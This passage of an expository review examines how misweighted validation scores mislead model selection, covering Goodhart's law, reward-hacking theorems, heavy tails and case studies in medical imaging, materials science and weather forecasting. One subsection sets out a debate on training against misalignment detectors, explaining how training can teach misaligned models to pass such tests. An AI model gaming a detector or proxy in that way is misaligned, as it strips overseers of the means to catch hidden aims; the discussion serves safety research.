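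Selecting by the score still raises the goal in all three rows, because the gain in B outweighs any loss in A. But with r = −0.5 and a goal of v·x_A + x_B, the expected change in the goal is proportional to 0.95 − 0.4v. This is negative when A matters more than about 2.4 times as much as B, and choosing a model at random would then serve the goal better than choosing by the score.

Stronger selection makes these effects larger but doesn't change their direction. With 1,000 candidates, κ is 3.24 and the loss in A at r = −0.5 grows from 1.05 to 1.36. The normal model therefore cannot produce the pattern often associated with Goodhart's law, in which optimisation helps at first and then does harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under ordinary behaviour, but ending up with a worse true reward than that behaviour gave.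 This cannot happen in the normal model, where selection raises G on average whenever M and G are positively correlated. For the goal to rise and then fall, the trade-off between regimes must get worse as scores improve, or the distributions must have more extreme values than the normal distribution.

### Overfitting the validation set

Selecting by a validation score also carries a more familiar risk, which is that the winner was lucky on the particular cases in the validation set. As *BRIDGE* (2026) explains, the score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance, but the highest of many noisy scores overstates on average how well the winner will do on new data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the size of the overstatement, for a fresh selection set, as

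(1 − h²)σκ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates.

More validation data shrinks this error, but it can make the effect of wrong weights worse. Take the case of r = −0.5 again and add measurement noise with the same variance as M itself, so that h² is 1/2. Then suppose the developer collects 100 times as many validation cases:

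| | Original validation set | 100 times as many cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement of the winner's score | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| Winner's x_B | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| Winner's x_A | −0.74 | −1.05 |

The extra data removes nearly all the overfitting. It also makes the loss in A about 40% larger, because the developer now follows the wrong score more accurately.

Overfitting may be small in practice. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) studied automated searches over many models and measured how much test accuracy was lost by choosing the model with the best validation score instead of the one with the best test score. The loss grew with the computing budget but reached only 0.27 percentage points, while a standard formula gave 1.30. Part of the difference arises because the two figures measure slightly different things. The searches also scored every candidate on the same cases, so any luck the candidates shared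 could not affect their order. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that the bias builds up while candidates are still close and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

*BRIDGE* lists three standard ways to reduce selection bias: nested cross-validation, statistical corrections for having selected the best-scoring model, and using separate data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three give a less biased estimate of the same average, but none changes how much weight the average gives each kind of case.

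Overfitting to the validation set and weighting its cases wrongly are easiest to confuse when the set contains the wrong mix of cases. *GeNeX* (2026) names a small and unrepresentative validation set as one cause of validation overfitting. Collecting more cases in the same way makes the set larger but does not correct the mix. A second sample collected that way can still help tell the two faults apart. If the winning model loses its lead on the new sample, the developer probably overfitted. If it keeps its lead but disappoints its users, the weights are a more likely cause.

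### Too little weight and no weight at all

The best-known mathematical account of proxy failure concerns goals that the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise every attribute at once. The paper's first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

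In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the proxy includes any two of these, total value eventually falls below its starting level. A second theorem shows that the loss can be as large as you like if moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable (a condition called compactness) and some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

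Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* separates proxies that omit features from proxies that include all of them with the wrong weights, and analyses the first kind. Neth accepts the first theorem but objects to the use of compactness for two reasons. The second theorem shows that optimisation would do harm if an omitted feature could fall far enough, but in practice the feature may not be able to fall that far. Compactness also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. This is a serious restriction for model selection, where a common goal such as accuracy cannot fall below zero.

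Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some feature omitted from the proxy starts above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they were at the start.

One of Neth's examples also shows how a low weight differs from no weight. The value of a state is A + B, where neither term can be negative and limited resources keep 2^A + 2^B to at most 20. Neth considers a proxy that leaves out one of the terms. The middle row below adds a proxy that gives that term a tenth of its proper weight.

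| Weight on A in the proxy | Final A | Final B | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 5.05 |
| 0 (omitted) | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Optimizing either faulty proxy lowers the value if A and B both start at 3, for a value of 6, but raises it if they both start at 2, for a value of 4. The low weight on A keeps it above zero because each further gain in B uses more resources than the last. If A and B instead traded off at a constant one-for-one rate, a weight of 0.1 would drive A to zero, as leaving it out does.

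A validation loss that cannot be negative, such as squared error, also limits how badly a model can do in an underweighted regime. The loss in regime k can be at most S/wₖ, where S is the aggregate loss and wₖ is the regime's weight. If a candidate has an aggregate loss of 0.3, its loss in a regime with a weight of 0.1 cannot exceed 3. With a weight of 0.001, the limit rises to 300, which offers little protection, and there is no limit if the score omits the regime.

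The list of candidates determines how wrong the weights can be before they cause an inversion. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a proxy that gives the rooms equal value. If their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

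Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies (rules for how an agent acts), some proxy that differs meaningfully from the goal will cause no inversions. If the set includes every policy, even those that choose actions at random, the only proxies that avoid inversions are those that are constant or rank policies exactly as the goal does. A developer with ten candidates can therefore use rougher weights than one who searches a very large space. The standard is also strict, because an inversion between two poor candidates violates it without affecting which model wins.

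In other settings, a small error in the weights is enough to cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives an intermediate step one twentieth of the reward for the real goal. After reaching the goal, the agent must go a long time without reward, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step permanently.

### What heavy tails add

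A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed that the effect of strong selection depends on these extremes. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and for most of their results assume that ξ is independent of G.

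If the goal G and the discrepancy ξ are both normal, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring candidates goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. The outcome is worse if G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the goal then rises at first but falls back to the level of unselected candidates, because extreme scores almost always come from extreme discrepancies. If both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 may justify selecting the top 14% of candidates but no fewer. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

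These theorems do not apply directly to wrong weights, because the discrepancy is not independent of the goal. In the two-regime model above, ξ is −0.9x_A, and x_A is part of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. For normal variables, they find that when selection keeps only candidates with M above a high threshold m, the expected goal is about

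m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. They assume that a is greater than b, which makes the result positive. For the equal-weight goal, the multiplier is 1.09 when r = 0 and 0.60 when r = −0.5. If A matters three times as much as B and r = −0.5, then b is greater than a (8.41 against 7), the assumption fails, and selection lowers the goal.

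Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal. Strong selection then drives the goal to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a worse example, in which the goal falls without limit even though the discrepancy averages zero at every level of the goal. Both are chosen examples, so they show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

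Heavy tails alone would do limited harm in the two-regime model. If the regimes are independent and quality in B follows a power law, the top score nearly always comes from an exceptional result in B, and the winner's expected quality in A falls from 0.25 to average. Selection still improves performance on the goal, which includes quality in B. It would do serious harm only if exceptional results in B came with very bad results in A, as they might in a model that has specialised.

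Losses cannot fall below zero, which also limits how good a validation score can look. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the heavy tail may instead be on the bad side of the goal, so a model with ordinary test scores may perform very poorly in use.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation that resembles misweighting, because the proxy and the goal used the same formula and differed in one number. The proxy underestimated how strongly a recommender system's past suggestions would shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and the tails looked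 light.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much stronger conclusion for general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy. They think a light tail is unlikely because the proxy leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained. Since developers cannot know in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, they want it limited, for example by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

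They acknowledge that their argument generalises from theorems about particular distributions, and a tail of unknown heaviness may still be light. The argument is also weaker when the only fault is in the weights, because a developer who can list the regimes and say how much each matters can correct the score. Limiting selection would reduce the loss in A, but also the gains in B.

### Training against a detector or selecting with it

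In 2025, AI alignment researchers disagreed about how to use misalignment detectors, which are tests meant to reveal whether an AI system has aims its developers did not intend. Some thought developers should use these tests only to select among finished models, never to train a model to pass them. Others replied that training on the test is sometimes better.

The case for selection starts from a hypothetical developer whose training ideas produce an aligned model (one with the intended aims) 10% of the time. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a small change would make any misaligned model pass. If the developer penalises failure during training, training will probably make that change, so misaligned models will pass too and the chance of an aligned model will stay at 10%. If the developer trains without the penalty and discards models until one passes,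 the chance is 50%, because 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of every 100 would pass. Supporters of this view concede that real validation differs from this example, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually keep the model with the highest score instead of the first one that passes.

The reply uses Bayes' rule. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the pass rate of aligned models and divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. Training on the detector makes the test less informative, but it may also increase the share of models that are aligned before the test. If it raised that share from 10% to 60% and made the test worthless, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is better than 50%. The critics also doubt that attempts are independent. Ideas from the same group of people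 may all fail for the same reason, in which case each failure is evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than the developer thought.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also says that selecting a model and changing a model's parameters can both lead to the same problem, in which optimisation increasingly favours the proxy's mistakes. The two-regime model suggests that they differ in degree. Picking the best of 100 candidates raises the proxy score by about 2.5 standard deviations, while training can produce combinations of strengths and weaknesses that no candidate in the pool has.

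Wrong weights complicate the case for selection, because a detector's error rate is itself an average over kinds of misalignment. Suppose the 90 misaligned models are split evenly between two kinds, and the detector passes 2% of the first and 18% of the second. The overall rate is still 10%, and a passing model still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But nine in ten of the misaligned models that pass are of the second kind, which is a problem if that kind is more dangerous. If all 90 were of the second kind, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall to 36%.

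If developers train on the detector, the same weights put strong pressure on the first kind of misalignment and weak pressure on the second. Training might then replace the first kind with the second. It might also actually reduce the first kind, and the developer could then keep a separate test, weighted towards the second kind, for selection. One participant in the dispute favoured a similar division, in which developers would train on almost none of the tests, use some to compare methods, and reserve the best to warn of misalignment. Another proposed training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the other detectors became at catching the remaining misbehaviour.

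## Has this misled choices in medicine, materials science and weather forecasting?

The clearest example of a wrong choice comes from materials science, where choosing models by how well they ranked one kind of energy gave worse results than using a single model throughout. In medicine, the best-known studies found weaknesses that an overall score hid, but they did not compare rival models. A 2026 study compared rival models and found two whose order reverses for collapsed lungs. In weather forecasting, squared error favours smooth forecasts, and whether that is a mistake depends partly on how people use the forecast.

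### Collapsed lungs on chest X-rays

A single medical label often covers several conditions. "Lung cancer", for example, includes tumours that differ in appearance and clinical importance. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term hidden stratification for data that contain unrecognised subsets of this kind. The largest subsets dominate the average score, and nobody can calculate the score for a small subset until someone notices it.

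Their main example was pneumothorax, in which air leaks between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. An untreated pneumothorax can kill. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. Patients who already have one are at much less risk.

The researchers examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. She then labelled the drains in the test set. The network's AUROC (the chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It had apparently learned to recognise the drains used to treat collapsed lungs as well as the collapsed lungs themselves.

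AUROC averages over the positive cases, so if treated and untreated patients are compared with the same negatives, each group's weight is its share of the positives. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the positive test images, so a one-point gain on treated patients (those with drains) offsets a four-point loss on untreated ones.

The published figures do not quite fit a drain share of 80%, which would give 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91, not 0.87. A share of 59% would give 0.87, and other annotators have also found fewer drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used labels for a random sample of the positive cases in ChestX-ray14, where 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women had a drain. The implicit weight on untreated patients could therefore be anything from a fifth to more than a half.

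Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found the same pattern in networks trained on a different dataset, CheXpert. They tested on 300 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 300 without. They changed only the positives between tests, so that all, none or half of them had drains.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gap. The study used MedCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained on X-rays and medical text. Pedersen and colleagues left the model's image network unchanged and trained only simple linear classifiers on its outputs.

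| Model and test images | AUROC overall | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained and tested on ChestX-ray14 (2019) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Networks trained and tested on CheXpert (2022) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The same networks tested on ChestX-ray14 (2022) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| MedCLIP with a linear classifier, ChestX-ray14 (2026) | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.812 |

The small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP avoids the problem, because the studies seem to have measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the negative cases by whether the patient had a drain. Their score for patients with drains therefore seems to measure how well a model distinguishes those with a collapsed lung from those without, and detecting the drain doesn't help with that. In the 2022 tests, none of the negative cases had a drain, so a network that only detected drains would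 have scored perfectly on the treated patients.

The drain labels for the negative cases were also unreliable. Another neural network had produced them, and when the researchers looked at five images, three labelled "no drain" did contain one. They still concluded that MedCLIP showed signs of relying on drains, because its confidence for patients with and without drains diverged in its later layers.

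None of these studies shows that researchers chose the wrong model. The 2019 study examined only one network. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest overall validation AUROC, but they did not report whether another checkpoint would have done better on untreated patients.

A developer might not notice such a problem because hospital records usually include a patient's sex but rarely note whether a drain is visible in the image. Olesen and colleagues found that a network's AUROC on CheXpert differed significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once both sexes had drains equally often. A developer who reweighted the validation score by sex would have missed most of the cause.

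Automatic searches can sometimes find the subsets on which a model does poorly. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the positive X-rays by the network's internal representation of them. Drains appeared in 84% of images in a group with few errors and 17% in a group with many. The same method failed to separate the known subsets in a set of bone X-rays.

A hip-fracture network also scored well overall, with an AUROC of 0.994, but did worse on subtle fractures. It found 98.1% of all fractures and 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four of them.

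### Two models whose order depends on the diagnosis

In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) compared five models that answer written questions about medical images. They asked 6,048 yes-or-no questions about X-rays from ChestX-ray14, such as whether an image showed evidence of a collapsed lung. The questions covered seven findings, with 432 positive and 432 negative images for each, so every finding had the same weight in the overall accuracy.

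The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "no" almost every time. The other four had these results:

| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all seven findings | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Accuracy, collapsed lung | 66.3% | 76.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Collapsed lungs found | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

The two models that scored zero would not have misled anyone choosing by overall accuracy, because their overall accuracy was also barely better than chance. The important comparison is between MedGemma and Lingshu. MedGemma has higher overall accuracy, but on the same images Lingshu found about 127 more collapsed lungs and raised about 37 more false alarms.

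The models ranked in the same order on a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. Lingshu found 86% of the collapsed lungs and raised false alarms on 25% of the images without one, while MedGemma found 47% and raised false alarms on 5%.

A hospital that wants a model to look for collapsed lungs would therefore choose the wrong one if it went by overall accuracy. MedGemma could still be the right choice for a hospital that cares about all seven findings, because it leads by an average of about 11 percentage points on the other six, while Lingshu leads by about 10 on collapsed lungs. Lingshu becomes the better choice only if collapsed lungs matter about as much as the other six findings combined.

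That calculation treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. For each finding, half of the images were positive, a far higher share than a hospital would see. The study shows that an inversion can occur between two real models, but it does not describe a hospital that made the wrong choice.

### Stable crystals and errors near zero

Most crystals that researchers propose by computer would break down into other materials if anyone made them. Density-functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, can estimate which ones would be stable, but it is slow, so researchers use faster machine-learning models to choose which crystals to test with DFT.

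A crystal's formation energy is its energy relative to the pure elements it contains. A crystal with a negative formation energy has less energy than the separate elements, but it may still break down into something with even less. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB with a formation energy of −1.0 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A proposed crystal A₃B could separate into AB and pure A, with half of the atoms in each, for an average of −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has a formation energy of −0.45 eV per atom, it is unstable because its energy is 0.05 eV per atom higher than that of the mixture.

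The convex hull is the lowest energy that known materials can reach at each composition. A crystal's energy above the hull is its energy minus the hull's energy at the same composition, and the crystal counts as stable if this difference is zero or less.

An error in the predicted energy matters only if it changes whether the crystal looks stable. A prediction that is 0.1 eV too low does no harm for a crystal 0.5 eV above the hull, but it makes a crystal 0.05 eV above the hull look stable. Mean absolute error, the average size of the errors, counts both mistakes equally.

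*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on 215,488 crystals, of which 15% were stable. One of the models, CGCNN, is a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds. Another, CGCNN+P, is the same network also trained on slightly distorted copies of each crystal. The table gives their results, including F1, which combines precision and recall into one number.

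| | CGCNN | CGCNN+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (eV per atom) | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| F1 | 0.507 | 0.500 |
| Precision (share of flagged crystals that are stable) | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| Recall (share of stable crystals flagged) | 60.5% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy | 81.8% | 78.6% |

CGCNN+P had an 18% lower error but was the worse classifier by F1, precision and accuracy. Riebesell and colleagues explain that more of its predictions lie very close to zero, where even a small error changes the classification.

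The difference in F1 is tiny, however, and CGCNN+P had the higher recall. At the published rates, it would find about 2,900 more stable crystals than CGCNN but flag about 12,500 more candidates. Which model is better therefore depends on how much effort it takes to check a candidate.

*CrystalJev* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of checking a candidate as a fraction of the value of finding a stable crystal. CGCNN+P is the better choice if that fraction is below about 0.23, and CGCNN is better above that. The paper's examples put a DFT calculation at 0.05, which would favour CGCNN+P, the model with the lower F1. F1, like mean absolute error, has implicit weights.

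Other results in *Matbench Discovery* are less ambiguous. Wrenformer had a lower mean absolute error than another network, MEGNet (0.110 versus 0.130), but its precision was 34.5%, compared with MEGNet's 45.2%. Predicting the average distance from the hull for every crystal gave an error of 0.124, which is lower than CGCNN's, although a constant prediction gives no basis for choosing between crystals.

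These inversions were all among the weaker models. The seven models with the lowest mean absolute errors were also the top seven by F1, in the same order. A developer choosing from all 13 by mean absolute error would have picked EquiformerV2 + DeNS, which was also the best classifier.

Models with lower error still have difficulty classifying crystals near the hull. Kang and colleagues analysed 65 models and looked at crystals with a predicted energy within 0.005 eV per atom of the hull. About half of these crystals would be stable if errors were symmetrical and stable and unstable crystals were equally common in that range. The stable share ranged from 19% to 46% for models that predict forces as well as energies and were trained on the Materials Project, a large public database.

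The main reason is that just above the hull there are more crystals than just below it. The researchers counted 1.6 times as many in the 0.025 eV above as in the 0.025 eV below, so errors make more unstable crystals look stable than the reverse. They modelled the number of crystals as growing exponentially with energy near the hull, at a rate κ. If a model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of s, the chance that a crystal predicted to lie exactly on the hull is stable is

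Φ(−κs)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The ratio of 1.6 implies that κ is about 19 per eV. The chance is then 43% for a model with a typical error of 0.010 eV and 32% for one with an error of 0.025 eV.

### Choosing by formation energy or by hull energy

In *Diagnostic Accuracy Is Not Deployment Value*, Sevi and Laulainen (2026) tested the choice of model directly. They used three models to rank 1,147 known crystals in 15 chemical systems. A chemical system is a set of elements, such as manganese, sodium and oxygen. Within each system, the crystals that a model ranked highest went to DFT. The researchers worked out how many DFT calculations a laboratory could skip and still find 90% or 95% of the crystals within 0.025 eV per atom of the hull.

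The baseline used the best single model, Orb V3, for every system. The alternative chose a model for each system by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of crystals that the model put in the right order of formation energy. Sevi and Laulainen calculated this accuracy from complete DFT results, so a bad choice cannot be due to a small validation sample.

Choosing models by pairwise accuracy saved a share of calculations 3.7 percentage points lower than using Orb V3 throughout, although choosing them by the actual screening result saved more than Orb V3. Pairwise accuracy led to worse choices because it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, including pairs of crystals that are both far too unstable to matter.

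Sevi and Laulainen then repeated the test, using energy above the hull instead of formation energy both to rank the crystals and to choose the model. They had the necessary predictions for only two of the models, so they also reran the original test with those two. The table gives the change in calculations saved, in percentage points, compared with the best single model.

| Models and ranking | Chosen by pairwise accuracy: 90% / 95% found | Chosen by screening result: 90% / 95% found |
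|---|---|---|
| Three models, formation energy | −3.7 / −3.7 | +0.9 / +2.9 |
| Two models, formation energy | −3.7 / −2.5 | +0.9 / 0.0 |
| Two models, hull energy | +1.1 / +4.1 | +1.6 / +4.1 |

When the crystals were ranked by hull energy, pairwise accuracy became a useful way to choose a model, and at 95% it did as well as choosing by the screening result itself. But most of the benefit came from the switch to hull energy, which by itself saved 8 to 19 percentage points more of the calculations for a given model.

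In a second example from the same study, the researchers used ten DFT results from each chemical system to correct the predictions of two of the models, and scored the corrections by pairwise accuracy over all the crystals together. Adding a constant to every prediction in a system raised this score by about 1.5 points but could not affect the screening, which only compares crystals within a system. A correction for each chemical element raised the score by more than 3 points, the most of any method they tried. But it reduced the share of calculations saved at 95% by 3.3 points for one model and 2.2 for the other, so the correction with the best validation score was worse for screening than no correction.

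These choices were wrong because the score selected an option that did worse on the stated goal. But they come from a small test on crystals whose energies researchers already knew, and the result for choosing models also depends on how much weight each chemical system gets. Five of the 15 systems contain 78% of the crystals. When Sevi and Laulainen weighted all systems equally, the loss of 3.7 points shrank to 0.3 at 90% and became a gain of 1.0 at 95%.

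A laboratory would also have to estimate pairwise accuracy first. Doing so from ten DFT calculations in each system took more computation than it saved, even with hull energy. The net loss was 5.0 points at 90% and 1.8 at 95%.

### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

Weather forecasters often score a forecast by its squared error, averaged over points on a map of the globe. Here the kinds of case are spatial scales, from weather systems thousands of kilometres wide down to individual storms.

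Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, start with a forecast of a single quantity. Let Y be the actual weather, measured as a departure from its average and scaled to have a variance of 1. Let X be the forecast, with an average of zero, a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with Y. The expected squared error is

E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY] = s² + 1 − 2rs

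which equals (s − r)² + 1 − r². The error is therefore lowest at s = r. Unless the forecast is perfect, r is less than 1, and the best score goes to a forecast that varies less than the weather does.

With a correlation of 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation (s = 1) has a squared error of 1.0, and a damped one (s = 0.5) has a squared error of 0.75. Predicting the average every day (s = 0) also gives 1.0, so by this measure the realistic forecast is no better than one with no information about how one day differs from another.

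This can lead to the wrong choice between two forecasting models. Suppose the first produces the damped forecast above, and the second produces forecasts with realistic variation and a correlation of 0.6 with the observed weather. The second follows the weather more closely, but its error is 0.80, so the first scores better. Choosing the first is a mistake even for a user who only wants a low squared error, because multiplying the second model's forecasts by 0.6 would reduce its error to 0.64.

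### The double penalty

A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place loses points twice, once for missing the storm where it happened and once for predicting it where it did not. Forecasters call this problem the double penalty.

Suppose a storm will raise the wind speed by 10 metres per second in one of two neighbouring map squares, and each is equally likely. A forecast that places the storm in one square has a total squared error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, an average of 100. Leaving out the storm also gives 100. Predicting an increase of 5 in both squares gives the lowest error, 50, although it describes a weak, wide storm that will not happen.

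The effect is stronger at small scales because small features are harder to predict. Subich and colleagues split the squared error into contributions from different wavelengths. The same formula applies at each wavelength, with its own correlation and amount of variation, so the best amount of variation is smallest where the correlation is lowest. Correlations are also lower for forecasts further into the future, which makes long-range forecasts even smoother.

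GraphCast is a neural network that forecasts global weather. During its training, the amount of variation in its temperature forecasts at a wavelength of about 400 km closely followed the forecasts' correlation with the real weather. This variation first fell quickly, then partly recovered as GraphCast learned to predict that scale better.

Small scales also have little weight in the total error. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) describe how the atmosphere's kinetic energy falls at smaller scales. Each halving of the wavelength cuts the energy to about an eighth, down to wavelengths of between 500 and 1,000 km. A forecast can therefore lose much of its fine detail without a noticeable increase in total error. Garg and colleagues tested ten AI weather models and found that every model trained on squared error had lost energy at small scales.

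### What a modified loss changed

Subich and colleagues changed the loss so that smoothing no longer pays. For a single quantity, the ordinary squared error is also equal to

(1 − s)² + 2s(1 − r)

where the first term penalises the wrong amount of variation and the second penalises imperfect correlation. A model can reduce the second term by lowering s, without predicting anything better. The new loss replaces the s in that term with the larger of s² and 1, so lowering s below 1 no longer reduces it. With a correlation of 0.5, the damped forecast now scores 1.25 and the realistic one still scores 1.0, so the order reverses.

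They applied this separately at each wavelength and continued training an existing version of GraphCast, which took about 26 days on a single graphics processor. The original model's five-day forecasts were missing a quarter of the energy at a wavelength of 1,250 km, which Subich and colleagues took as the limit of its effective resolution. They put the new version's limit at 160 km, but used a different criterion because the new version had too much energy at wavelengths below about 160 km rather than too little.

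The change made a practical difference to forecasts of tropical cyclones between June and September 2022. The original model forecast storms that were too weak, and the error grew at longer range. The new version's storms were about as strong as those in the weather centre's own data, which also slightly underestimated their strength. Both versions predicted the storms' paths equally well. The new version also forecast strong surface winds more realistically, but its short-range rainfall forecasts were worse.

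The researchers also gave GraphCast the same amount of extra training with ordinary squared error, and its forecasts stayed smooth, so the new loss was responsible for the sharper forecasts. Some other gains came partly from the extra training. For example, Subich and colleagues combined forecasts with different starting times and scored them as a set. For five-day forecasts of geopotential, which is related to the height of a pressure level, the error fell from 84.3 to 80.5 with the new loss and to 82.1 with the ordinary one.

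This experiment is about the loss used in training, so it does not prove that anyone selected the wrong finished model. Some evidence suggests that selection has the same problem, though. Garg and colleagues ranked their ten models by squared error and by correlation, which does not depend on how strongly a forecast varies, and the rankings differed for some forecast lengths. Smoothing could explain the difference, but so could a constant bias.

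Comparisons between AI models and physics-based ones carry a similar risk, since squared error rewards smoothing that only the AI models have learned. WindBorne Systems reported that its AI model, WeatherMesh-3, had a lower error than a leading physics-based forecast on 689 of 690 measures. In *WeatherMesh-3* (Du, Kim and colleagues, 2025), its researchers warned that nobody had optimised the physics-based forecast for that score. GraphCast's developers had checked for this problem by blurring the forecasts by the amount that minimised their error before comparing them. According to Subich and colleagues, smoothing did not fully account for GraphCast's advantage.

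### When a smooth forecast is the right one

Smooth forecasts have a legitimate use. As Garg and colleagues explain, the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of all the outcomes that are possible given what the forecaster knows. Squared error is therefore the right score for someone who wants that average, and the detail missing from the forecast is detail nobody could have predicted.

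Du and colleagues say that a blurry forecast with a lower error is often less useful than a sharper one with a slightly higher error, although they give no evidence from users. A simple example supports their claim. Suppose the wind is equally likely to be 10 or 40 metres per second, and the damage it does is proportional to the cube of its speed. A forecast of the average speed, 25 metres per second, would imply less than half of the average damage over the two outcomes.

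Forecasters can meet both needs with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible outcome. Averaging the forecasts gives the smooth forecast, and averaging the damage calculated from each one gives the expected damage. Du and colleagues found that averaging more members of a 51-member ensemble made the forecast more accurate and more blurred, as expected from the formula for squared error. But if a developer chooses the individual members by squared error, each one is likely to be too smooth, and the ensemble will also underestimate the damage.

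## Does average loss pick the right language model, reward model or image generator?

Average loss is a good guide to how well a language model handles short text but a poor guide to how well it uses a long document, because few words depend strongly on anything far back. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, have a similar problem because the best answers make up a small share of the validation pairs, even though training pushes the language model toward those answers. For image generators, the weight each case gets in the average depends on whether the developer measures error in the image or in the noise, and two generators with almost the same error can produce images of very different quality.

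### Why nearby text dominates the average

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its average loss is the cross-entropy per token. Perplexity puts the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 10 equally likely tokens. Taking the exponential of the average loss does not change the order of the candidates, so selecting by perplexity gives the same model.

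Each of the n tokens has the same weight. Suppose a contract ends with the sentence "The penalty for late delivery is therefore £12,500." A model can predict most of that sentence from grammar and the previous few words. It needs to find a clause that may be a hundred pages back only to predict the amount, and the amount's tokens are a small part of the average.

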